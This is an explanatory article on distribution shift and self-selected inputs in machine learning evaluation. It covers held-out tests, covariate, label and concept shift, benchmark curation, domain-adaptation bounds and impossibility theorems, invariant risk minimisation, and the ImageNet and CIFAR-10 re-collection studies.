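# Distribution shift and self-selected inputs in the evaluation of machine learning

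## What curated tests assume and who chooses the inputs

A machine learning system is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Distribution shift is a difference between the examples used to train or test the system and the inputs it receives later. "Distribution" means how often each kind of input, with its correct answer, occurs in a given setting. Distribution shift matters because people judge these systems mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks consist of curated data, which somebody selected, filtered, labelled or formatted before any system was given it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks as the dominant method of evaluation in the field, where a new algorithm gains acceptance largely by beating the best earlier score.

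In use, a machine learning system receives new inputs, the inputs change over time, and some exist only because of something the system did earlier. It is an open question how well a score on curated data predicts performance on such inputs, and whether a learning system can choose well for itself what to observe, ask about or train on. These questions are connected because, if no fixed dataset covers the world, a person or a system has to keep deciding what data to collect next.

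### The held-out test

A developer splits a dataset into two parts, fits the system to one, and counts its errors on the other, the held-out test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

An input x and its correct answer y have a joint distribution p(x, y). The developer wants to know the system's expected error on cases drawn from p, but she can compute only its average error on the n cases in the test set. If those cases are independent draws from p, and nobody used them in building the system, the average is an unbiased estimate of the expected error, and statisticians can bound how much the two are likely to differ for a given n. This reasoning does not depend on how the system works inside, so a developer can test a system that nobody understands on a problem that nobody can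 describe mathematically. This explains much of the method's appeal.

However, this reasoning applies only to cases drawn from p. If later cases come from another distribution q, the test score estimates the wrong quantity, and a larger test set only makes that estimate more precise.

The condition that nobody used the test cases is also harder to meet than it looks. Netflix met it in its 2006 to 2009 competition to predict film ratings by holding back about three million ratings, using half for the public leaderboard and the other half to choose the winner. Most benchmarks have no second held-out set like this. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note, in the *Datasets* chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations, and that developers use the last result to adjust their next model.

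The same chapter describes how one famous benchmark, MNIST, came to satisfy the assumption of a single distribution. The American standards institute NIST had published images of handwritten digits, with training digits from 2,000 Census Bureau employees and test digits from 500 high school students. The researchers who turned these into MNIST, for two decades a standard exercise in computer vision, mixed the two groups before splitting them again. They did this because, with the original split, nobody could tell how much of a score reflected learning the digits and how much reflected coping with a change of writers. But a digit reader in a post office has to cope with a change of writers, and an MNIST score does not measure how well it would do so.

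### What can change

The distribution p(x, y) factors as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), and the standard types of shift differ in which factor changes. In a small firm's spam filter trained on last year's mail, for example, the input x is a message and the answer y is "spam" or "wanted".

Suppose the firm starts selling in France, and French messages rise from one in a hundred to one in three. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs, p(x), changes but the correct answer for each message does not. The filter may still get worse, because it was trained on very few French messages.

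Suppose instead that a spammer gets hold of the firm's address list, and spam rises from 10 percent of the mail to 50 percent. Spam and wanted mail each look the same as before. This is label shift, in which p(y), the frequency of the answers, changes while p(x|y) stays the same. The harm it can do is easy to overlook. Say the words "final notice" occur in 20 percent of spam and 2 percent of wanted mail. Last year a message with those words was spam about 53 times in 100. After the change it is spam about 91 times in 100, and a filter that still uses last year's odds lets too much spam through.

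Finally, the manager decides that suppliers' newsletters now count as spam, so the same newsletter has a different correct label than it had last week. This is concept shift, a change in p(y|x), and training the filter on more of last year's mail would not have helped.

The types of shift can overlap. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *Environment and Distribution Shift*, recommends assuming label shift when the answer causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, and adds that covariate shift and label shift can hold at once when the input fully determines the answer. If the text of every message showed for certain whether it was spam, the flood of spam could also be described as a change in the mix of inputs. The two descriptions differ for the ambiguous messages, those containing "final notice". Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, *distribution shift*, treat labels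 such as "temporal" or "environmental" shift as mostly a separate way of classifying shifts. Those labels name the source of a change without specifying which factor changed, so "temporal" could describe all three of the firm's problems, which arose over time.

It also matters whether the later cases come from a new source. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, divides data into domains, such as the hospital that made a tissue slide or the camera that took a wildlife photograph. In domain generalisation, the test domains are absent from training, as when a tumour detector trained on slides from some hospitals is tested on slides from another. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in training, but in different proportions. *WILDS* measures domain generalisation by average error and subpopulation shift by error on the worst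 group, since an average can hide a group on which the system fails. In the paper's land-use example, a model trained on satellite images from several regions was 55.3 percent accurate on the Americas and 32.8 percent on Africa. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the two shifts is less clear when a domain is present in training but very rare.

### When the training data is most of the web

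An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. These terms only have meaning relative to a stated training set. For the spam filter, that set is last year's mail, which anyone at the firm can inspect. No such check is possible for foundation models, the large systems that companies train on broad mixtures of text, images and code before adapting them to particular uses.

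*Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, gave the size of training corpora as one reason why so little work existed on detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs for language models, since it makes it hard to tell what a model was not trained on. The older method was to leave some categories out of training and present them later as novelties. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images together with text, calls that method unverifiable for such models because their training data has no closed list of categories.

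*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs separately for each stage of training. Companies train foundation models first on a huge general corpus, then on pairs of instructions and responses, then on data about which responses people prefer. An input is OOD for a stage if it is sufficiently improbable under that stage's distribution, so a coding request in an odd format can be familiar from the general corpus but unlike the instruction data. If the model then fails, it fails at following the instruction, and more knowledge of code would not help. Wang and colleagues add that outsiders often see the early distributions only in part or not at all.

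The claim that a web-trained model succeeded or failed "out of distribution" has no definite meaning on its own. A tester can establish something more modest, for example that she wrote the question after training ended or that she never published it.

### The choices inside a benchmark

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that the statement "The state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%" cannot be true or false, because the number depends so heavily on which images are used. People choose a benchmark's inputs, starting with what to collect. TIMIT, an early speech benchmark, consists of sentences read aloud by 630 speakers, most of them employees of Texas Instruments. Seventy percent of the speakers were men and about 92 percent were white. The best-known image benchmark, a 2012 selection from the ImageNet database, has 1,000 categories, of which 118 are dog breeds and three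 are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). Barocas and his co-authors could not fully establish why, but they point to an interest at the time in distinguishing classes that look alike.

Curators then filter what they have gathered. TIMIT's makers recorded a few speakers with foreign accents or speech impairments but left them off the published disc. Filtering can also remove the easier cases. Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if its shift caused a substantial drop in performance, and they excluded several that didn't meet this test, including one of driving scenes from different places. This makes sense for researchers who want hard cases to work on, but it means that nobody can use WILDS to estimate how often real shifts do harm.

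Someone then has to label the data. For ImageNet, about 49,000 online workers checked whether each picture that a search engine or photo site returned for a category actually showed that category. Someone also has to choose what the labels mean. In a popular dataset from the 1994 American census, the task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Nearly all the women and Black people in the data fell below that threshold, so a standard model is more accurate for them than for everyone else. A different threshold would have given different results for the same model.

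Test makers also choose the format and phrasing of the inputs. The makers of MNIST scaled and centred each digit; similarly, the makers of a language model test word each question and specify what form the answer should take. Finally, they choose how to score the answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, counts the scoring rule as part of a language model's evaluation distribution because models and their developers may specialise in whatever earns points.

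### New to whom?

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations the system has not encountered before. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. The distinction matters because a task that is new to a system may be familiar to its developers. They can build their foresight into the program, and a test of system-centric generalisation then counts it as the program's own ability.

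Chollet also ranked generalisation by degree. A program that plays noughts and crosses by searching every position shows none, since nothing about the game is uncertain. Local generalisation means handling new cases from a known distribution, as when a classifier trained on many photographs of cats and dogs sorts new ones. Held-out tests measure this kind. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of tasks, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before. In 2019 Chollet saw extreme generalisation only in living things and thought that arguably no AI system had reached broad generalisation, but he was assessing much weaker systems than today's.

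Adding more tasks to a test does not by itself turn a measurement of skill into a measurement of flexibility, because developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare for them. Chollet made this criticism of benchmarks and proposed using tasks unknown to both the system and its developers. He published a first set, ARC, whose descendant ARC-AGI-3 puts systems into unfamiliar games without instructions. Training on the web has since made it harder to ensure that tasks are new to the system, because a puzzle none of the developers has seen may still have appeared in the training data, for example in a forum post. Evaluators now need to check separately that a task is new to the developers and that it is new to the model.

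The word "open-ended" also has two meanings here. Wang and colleagues call a deployment open-ended if nobody can list or bound, at design time, the shifts that may occur. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) applies the word to a system that produces artifacts, and calls the system open-ended if it is both novel and learnable to an observer. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, some still later T′ has E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)], so an observer who stopped learning would always have larger expected errors ahead. It is learnable if E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T, so seeing more artifacts always reduces the expected error.

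A television showing random static fails the test because nothing novel remains once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. A television that keeps jumping to arbitrary new channels also fails, because the old channels don help the observer predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues also describe AdA, an agent that learned from a space of 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, and they call it open-ended for about that long. Open-ended conditions in Wang's sense may not be learnable. If past experience has no bearing on what comes next, every learner fails, so a test built that way would measure nothing.

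### Four ways to get an input

A learner can receive its inputs from others, pick them from a pool, seek them by acting or asking, or generate them. The spam filter can do all four. If the firm gives it an archive of labelled mail, it doesn't choose its inputs. If it selects five hundred messages from a pool of a million unlabelled ones for an employee to label, it is doing active learning, and the pool limits what it can find. If it lets a doubtful message through to see whether the recipient deletes it, or asks the recipient, it is exploring, which means accepting a worse result now in return for information. It can also write imitation spam and train on that, which takes little effort but adds no outside evidence about what spammers are doing.

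Inputs of the last three kinds are self-selected. That term leaves open who chose them, since an engineer may have written the filter's selection rule. Even a filter that never selects on purpose shapes its own data, because recipients may never get to judge the messages it blocks.

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argued that self-selection should become central to the field, which was moving from "learning from data" to "learning what data to learn from". In their view, every fixed dataset is incomplete, because there is no end of facts about the world, and stationary, while the world keeps changing. Their running example is a virtual assistant that books taxis and recommends films, and that becomes outdated as products, events and language change. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from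 rewards, does not remove the problem. Its practitioners have always studied exploration, but its agents mostly train in simulators, which contain only what their designers put in. Jiang and colleagues therefore want an outer loop that keeps searching for new data or environments, around an inner loop that trains the model on what the search has found so far.

Jiang and colleagues claim that increasingly general intelligence arises "if and only if" open-ended exploration drives it. They defend the "only if" by arguing that there is no reason to expect an agent that explores less to end up with more abilities. This supports the need for somebody to explore, but it does not show that the learner must do it. They allow for either possibility themselves when they ask what data "the system designer (or the system itself)" should collect next.

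In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) consider who chooses what a model learns from, and argue that learning is "outsourced" to human experts. Engineers collect, format and curate the data and design a training recipe for each stage, and after release the model learns "essentially nothing". A toddler with a new toy, by contrast, moves between watching, trying, listening and imagining on its own. Dupoux and colleagues hold that a larger training set cannot cure the mismatch with real life, for two reasons. There will always be rare cases that the data misses, although more data makes them less frequent. Change over time is the harder obstacle, because no amount of old data contains it. They propose joining a component that learns by observation to one that learns by action, with a controller that switches between them and takes over the filtering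 that people now do by hand.

Even if people now choose the inputs and fixed data is inadequate, a machine that chose its own inputs might choose worse than the engineers do.

One reply is that broad training data leaves little that is truly new. *From Approximation to Emergence* says that a broad mixture makes many target domains "less exotic", since the model may have been trained on similar language, code or patterns of reasoning. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), however, says that even the largest models remain "fundamentally bounded" by their training data. Both claims are general, and how well each holds depends on the type of shift. Breadth is a good answer to covariate shift, since an unusual input probably resembles something in the corpus, but it doesn't help with a rule that changed last week or a private document. Breadth also makes the reply hard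 to check, as it does any claim that an input is OOD for such a model.

The other reply is that recent systems already gather their own information. An agent is a model inside a harness, the software that feeds it inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions, so that it can search, run programs or ask a person. Wang and colleagues argue that no feasible adjustment of a model's parameters can handle some inputs, such as questions about events after training, and that a system that can look things up can handle more. They admit that the formal version of this argument is "tautological by design". To count as an agent by their standard, a system must diagnose how an input is unfamiliar, choose among responses, use some outside resource and check the result. A system that always retrieves documents before answering does not qualify, because it does not choose its response, and they concede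 that many well-known systems do not meet the standard.

An agent may also look up a fact without learning it, leaving its model unchanged. The complaint of Dupoux and colleagues therefore still applies unless the harness stores what the agent found and the agent later uses it well. Wang and colleagues also concede that agents can fail in new ways, by retrieving the wrong document or compounding an early error, though a person can inspect a retrieved document. They make no general claim about whether current retrieval systems outperform current fine-tuned models, and call it an empirical question.

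## What mathematics guarantees when inputs change

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a held-out test score is likely to be from the true value. For n independent test cases from the distribution p, the probability that a fixed classifier's test error differs from its true error on p by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 cases, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the test error is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true error. With 10,000 cases, the margin is about 1.4 points.

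The proof has two steps. First, each test case scores 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Because the case comes from p, the expected score is the true error on p. Second, because the draws are independent, high and low scores tend to cancel, and the average lands near its expected value. The first step uses the same-distribution assumption, so nothing in the proof connects the average to the error on another distribution q. Ben-David (2012) notes in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that most guarantees in statistical learning assume an unchanging environment. Domain adaptation is the study of what a learner can do without that assumption, when it trains on a source domain and has to work in a different target domain.

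### Reweighting a test score

Suppose a system is right on 95 percent of type A inputs and 60 percent of type B inputs. On a test of 900 A cases and 100 B cases, it gets 855 + 60 = 915 right, a score of 91.5 percent. If the two types are equally common in use, its accuracy there is 77.5 percent. This is a pure covariate shift, because the mix of inputs changes while the system and the difficulty of each type stay the same.

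A tester who knows the new proportions can correct the score by importance weighting. She weights each test case by the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in the test, which is 0.5/0.9 (about 0.56) for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B. The 855 correct A answers then count as 475 and the 60 correct B answers as 300, for a total of 775 out of 1,000. In general, the expected error on q equals the expected value on p of the error times q(x)/p(x), if the correct answer to each input stays the same and every input that occurs under q can also occur under p. Statisticians call the second condition overlap.

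The correction makes the estimate noisier, because half of it now depends on 100 cases. The standard error rises from about 0.8 to about 2.5 percentage points. If the test had contained only one B case, that case would have had a weight of 500 and determined half the score.

In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) weighted training examples by the same ratio and worked out when this gives the best predictions. With plenty of data, the ratio is the best weight if the model is too simple to represent the true relationship. For example, a straight line can't fit all of a curve well, but the weights make it fit well where the future inputs will be. If the model can represent the true relationship, equal weights are best because uneven ones only add noise. For samples of moderate size, the best weights lie between equal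 weights and the full ratio.

Now suppose 10 percent of real inputs are of a type C that never occurred in the test, and A and B share the rest equally. A and B contribute 0.45 × 95 + 0.45 × 60 = 69.75 points. C could contribute anything from 0 to 10, so accuracy in use is between 69.75 and 79.75 percent. The weight for C would be 0.1/0, which is undefined. A million more cases from the old test distribution would leave the interval just as wide. The tester could guess that C is as hard as B, which would give 75.75 percent, but the test provides no evidence for that guess.

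### A bound on the error in a new domain

Real inputs rarely come sorted into types with known frequencies. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, therefore looked for a bound that needs only labelled data from the source and unlabelled data from the target. For tasks with two possible answers, and for any rule h in the set H of rules that the learner can choose from, they proved that

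ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

The left side is the rule's error on the target. The first term on the right is its error on the source, which an ordinary test set estimates.

The second term is half the distance between the two domains. Any two rules in H may disagree more often on inputs from one domain than on inputs from the other, and the distance d is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rates over all pairs of rules. It ignores differences between the domains that do not affect how often any pair of rules in H disagrees. It also does not depend on the correct answers, so a tester can estimate it from unlabelled inputs by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better that classifier does, the larger the distance. Finding the best such classifier is usually computationally intractable, so in practice people approximate it.

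The third term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H can achieve.

The proof compares h with the best shared rule, h*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. By the definition of d, this rate differs from their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½d. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

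Nobody can estimate λ without target labels, because it includes a rule's error on the target data. In the spam filter example, the manager's decision to count suppliers' newsletters as spam doesn't change the messages, so the distance is zero, and the filter still does as well on last year's mail. But every possible rule gets each newsletter wrong under either the old definition or the new one, so if newsletters make up 10 percent of the mail, λ is at least 10 percent. No amount of unlabelled mail would reveal the change, because the messages are the same under both definitions.

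The bound is also loose. In the A and B example, the source error is 8.5 percent. If H contains two rules that disagree on every B case and on no A case, half the distance is 0.5 − 0.1, or 40 percentage points. Even if λ is zero, the bound on the error in use is then 48.5 percent, while the actual error is 22.5 percent. The full theorem adds a term for sampling error in the estimate of the distance, and this term grows with the flexibility of H. For linear rules over just nine measurements, with 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each domain, it adds about 20 points. The bound is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting an error rate.

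Sometimes a learner has a few labelled target examples, as when a new email user has marked a handful of messages as spam. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues also analysed this case, using a learner that minimises α times its error on the target examples plus (1 − α) times its error on the source examples. The bound multiplies the distance and λ by (1 − α), so they matter less as the learner gives more weight to the target. The best α depends on how far apart the domains are and how much data there is from each. On a real sentiment classification task, intermediate values of α beat using only the source data, only the target data, or an equal weighting of all examples.

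The bound suggests training a neural network to learn features whose distribution is the same in both domains, so that the distance term vanishes. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a simple counterexample in which a network does this and has a small source error, but still fails on the target. A spam filter could fail in the same way if it gave French and English messages the same overall distribution of features, but gave French invoices the features of English spam. In the bound, the distance term would vanish but λ would increase, and only the first change can be measured with unlabelled data.

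### What no algorithm can do

The bound leaves open whether a better algorithm could work under weaker assumptions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, considered three assumptions: the domains are close in the sense of d, λ is small, and the shift is a covariate shift. Closeness and a small λ together were already known to be enough, even for the simplest learning method. Many researchers had relied on covariate shift instead, because intuitively learning should carry over if every input keeps its correct answer. The paper proves that, when the learner has no labels from the target, covariate shift cannot replace either of the other two assumptions under any algorithm.

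One construction puts the inputs at evenly spaced points along a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all with the answer 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones. H consists of thresholds, rules that output 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Two thresholds disagree on a stretch of the line, and every stretch holds nearly equal shares of the odd and even points, so the distance between source and target is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no point occurs in both domains and so no point has two different answers. But the even points might all have the answer 1 or all have the answer 0, and the learner receives the same data in both cases. The target error rates of any rule it produces add up to 100 percent across the two cases, so the rule is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

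No real dataset alternates like this, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that the example still works if each missing point gets a very small probability, so that the domains formally overlap. They also give a reason to think that real data share the underlying problem. When there are vastly more possible inputs than examples, as with emails, the same input will hardly ever appear in both samples, so the assumption that identical inputs have identical answers can rarely be used. Importance weighting worked for A and B because the tester had many cases of each type and assumed that new B cases would be, on average, like the old ones.

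The same paper shows that weighting can do serious harm. In its example, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the answer is 1 everywhere except between 0.85 and 0.95, where it is 0. The target inputs all lie between 0.95 and 1. The best threshold rule on the source predicts 1 below 0.85 and 0 above it, so its only errors on the source are above 0.95. Weighting the training examples toward the target moves the cut-off to 1. If the target's answers are 1, as they are in the source, this cuts the target error from 100 percent to zero. If the target's answers are 0, the unweighted rule is always right on the target and the weighted rule is always wrong. The learner's data do not distinguish the two cases. The second case is not a covariate shift, because the answers have changed, but combining the example with the alternating points gives a version in which covariate shift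 holds in both cases.

Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found settings in which collecting unlabelled inputs from the target domain, which is often cheap, provably helps because those inputs can make up most of the examples needed.

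These are worst-case results, so they do not mean that systems will fail. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues write that adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines. Their theorems imply that when adaptation works without target labels, something more than covariate shift must relate the two domains.

### Looking for causes

Causation is one candidate for that extra relation. If a system predicts an outcome from its causes, and the mechanism linking them stays the same, other things can change without invalidating the prediction.

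*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert, so the network learns the landscape and fails on cows photographed on a beach. The share of cows on grass might be 80 percent in one country and 90 percent in another. This variation is a clue that grass is not part of what makes something a cow, but pooling and shuffling the pictures removes it. The paper makes this criticism of MNIST, whose makers mixed the two groups of writers to get a clean test. It proposes keeping data from different places, times or conditions apart, as separate environments, and looking for patterns that hold in all of them.

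Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical example in which X₁ causes Y, which in turn causes X₂. We can think of these as rainfall, the level of a river and the reading of a gauge in the river. The task is to predict the level. In one environment, the rainfall and the other influences on the river each have a variance of 10, and the best linear prediction gives a weight of 0.09 to rainfall and 0.91 to the gauge. In another, the variances are 20 and the best weights are 0.05 and 0.95. In both environments, a prediction from rainfall alone is less accurate, but its weight is exactly 1. If the gauge then sticks at a million, every rule that relies on it becomes useless, while the rainfall rule works as before. Training on the pooled data would produce a rule that relies on the gauge. So would minimising the worst error across the training environments, which Arjovsky and colleagues show is equivalent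 to pooling them with different weights.

An older method, invariant causal prediction, searches for a set of variables that predicts the outcome with the same pattern of errors in every environment. It needs variables that could plausibly be causes, which single pixels are not. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant for data such as images. It learns a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w on top of it. It minimises the total error over the training environments, under the constraint that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in each environment separately. A representation that includes a feature such as grass, whose relation to the answer varies, should violate this constraint, because the best way to use the feature differs between environments. Solving this problem exactly is very hard, so in practice IRM replaces the constraint with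 a penalty that grows as w departs from the best classifier in any environment.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains that the main guarantee for IRM applies when Φ and w are both linear and the training environments are diverse enough. Under those conditions, a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all other environments.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many training environments invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs in a model of classification. In their model, each input mixes invariant features, whose relation to the answer never changes, with environmental features, whose relation to it differs between environments. In the linear case, IRM recovers the ideal predictor if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise,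 its solution relies on environmental features, and some predictor that uses only those features even has a lower training error than the ideal one. These results assume unlimited data from every environment, so more data from the same environments would not help. For complex data such as images, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the environmental features to far outnumber the environments.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that there is a predictor that nearly satisfies the IRM objective and behaves almost exactly like the ideal one on the training distribution, but reverts to the ordinary solution when the environment is different enough. If the environmental correlations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. This result is weaker than the linear one, because a network in training might not end up at that predictor. But the IRM objective does not rule it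 out, and neither do several later variants, to which they extend their theorems. A learner therefore cannot count on a handful of environments to identify which features are causal, though this does not refute the causal idea itself.

### Variables that nobody recorded

The methods so far use the information in the input. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) considers shifts in information that a language model does not have. This information may never have been in the text, such as who wrote a comment or who labelled it, or the model may have lost it when turning the text into numbers. Reweighting by the information the model does represent corrects neither kind of shift.

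Lin and colleagues assume that covariate shift and overlap would hold if the unrecorded variables were also taken into account. They show that the usual adjusted estimate then differs from the true expected loss on the target by at most ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν. Two of these factors, σ and ν, can be estimated from the data. σ measures how badly the recorded information predicts the model's losses, and ν measures how uneven the importance weights are. The other three factors describe the unrecorded variables. C_Y is how much they would help to predict the losses, C_D is how much they would change the weights, and ρ is how strongly those two effects are correlated.

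In the A and B example, a tester who cannot tell the types apart gives every case a weight of 1, and her estimate of the error stays at 8.5 percent. Here σ is about 0.28 and ν is 1. Someone who could see the types would calculate that C_Y is about 0.38, C_D about 1.33 and ρ exactly 1. The product of all five is 0.14, and adding 14 points to 8.5 gives 22.5 percent, the true error. However, the tester cannot calculate C_Y, C_D and ρ without knowing the types, and if she knew them she could reweight and would not need the bound. In practice she has to assume values for these three factors. Lin and colleagues suggest hiding some variables that she has, measuring how much they matter, and using that as a guide to the ones she lacks.

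Lin and colleagues tested the bound with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on competition mathematics. The source was MATH, a well-known problem set that was probably in the model's training data, and the targets were two altered versions of it. One changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the logic of the problems. The usual adjustment overestimated performance on both, and by more when the logic had changed. As the assumed strength of the missing variables rose, the worst-case estimate fell to the true performance. But Lin and colleagues used the correct answers to the target problems to find where the two matched, so the test shows that suitable values exist, but not that someone without those answers would have picked them.

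Their experiments trained simple linear models to do well in the worst case that the bound allows, while varying the assumed strength of the missing variables, ρ × C_Y × C_D. On sentences rated for how positive they are, performance on the target was best at a strength of about 0.8. On a hate speech task, with training comments from Reddit and test comments from the site Gab, it was best at about 0.06. In both cases, assuming some strength beat the standard adjustment and assuming too much hurt performance, but the best value differed more than tenfold between the tasks. The bound also assumes overlap, so it gives no guarantee for type C.

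### Which assumptions anyone can check

A theorem can establish that certain assumptions are enough for a guarantee, for instance that the domains are close and share a good rule, or that a linear problem comes with more environments than environmental features. Finding out whether a particular hospital or mail server meets those assumptions takes evidence about that hospital or server. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues wanted assumptions that are mathematically precise, strong enough to support a guarantee, and possible for an expert in the field of application to judge. Their impression in 2010 was that very few of the assumptions in use met all these requirements.

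A tester can use unlabelled inputs from the deployment to estimate the distance between domains, and she may notice a type C if it looks unlike anything in the test. She cannot use them to determine whether the correct answers have changed, whether one rule could work in both domains, or how much the unrecorded variables matter. For that she needs either labelled cases from the deployment or outside knowledge, such as a doctor's understanding that a disease causes the same symptoms in both hospitals.

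If she can label 1,000 cases drawn at random from real use, Hoeffding's inequality again puts her estimate within about 4.3 percentage points of the truth with 95 percent confidence, without any assumption about how use differs from the original test. The guarantee covers only the period she sampled. If the inputs change the following month, perhaps because of the system's own decisions, she has to draw and label a new sample or rely on assumptions again.

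## Image classifiers on re-collected and naturally shifted data

Researchers have often collected and labelled new pictures to test how well image classifiers do on them compared with the original benchmark. Pictures are easy to gather and many trained classifiers are free to download, so this field has an unusually long record of testing the same systems on both old and new data.

### Telling datasets apart

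Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known datasets to name the dataset an image came from. It was right on 39 percent of new images, compared with 8 percent for guessing, although the makers of most of the datasets had wanted a varied sample of the visual world. Its accuracy was still rising as they added training data.

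Some of the differences were to be expected, since one team might collect city scenes and another countryside. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier still identified the correct dataset 61 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and LabelMe's cars were often partly hidden behind other objects.

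They then measured how much these habits lowered the performance of a classifier that finds pictures containing cars. They used average precision, a score out of 100 that is high when the classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without them. Averaged over six datasets, the score was 53.4 when training and test pictures came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they came from different ones. A classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 96.9 on Caltech-101 and 26.7 on the other datasets. One trained on PASCAL VOC scored only 35.2 on PASCAL VOC but 32.6 on the other datasets, so it did better on unfamiliar datasets despite its much lower score on its own. A shift can also raise a score. Classifiers trained to find people in PASCAL pictures did better on the other datasets than on PASCAL itself, because some of the others were much easier.

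What a car classifier learns also depends on the pictures without cars in its training dataset. When Torralba and Efros tested classifiers with pictures without cars drawn from all six datasets, performance fell by about 20 percent for three of the datasets. Those classifiers had learned to tell cars from the other things in one dataset, which is easier than telling cars from everything else.

In 2025 *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* repeated the game with modern neural networks and three very large image collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. The network named the right collection for 84.7 percent of new images, compared with 33 percent for guessing. It had also learned features that were useful for other tasks, which memorising individual images would not explain. The distance between even these broad collections is therefore large in the sense used in Ben-David's bound, though a system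 trained on one will not necessarily do badly on another.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. A broad range of classifiers lost 4 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on it. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to ImageNet. The researchers took candidate pictures from Flickr, the photo site that ImageNet's makers had used, chose them from a similar period to the originals, and gave online workers nearly the same labelling instructions. The new test set had 10,000 pictures.

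Every classifier did worse on the re-collected test set, by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and that of AlexNet, the influential network from 2012, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent. Chance cannot account for these drops, because the sampling error with 10,000 pictures is about one percentage point.

Later models lost the least accuracy on the new pictures, which is evidence against the obvious explanation for the drop, overuse of the old test set. Developers had been adjusting their models to that set for most of a decade, so some of the apparent progress might have been specific to its pictures. If so, the later models should have lost the most, because they had been adjusted the most. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 to about 1.7 points. The order of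 the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out a milder effect, in which overuse inflated every score by roughly the same amount.

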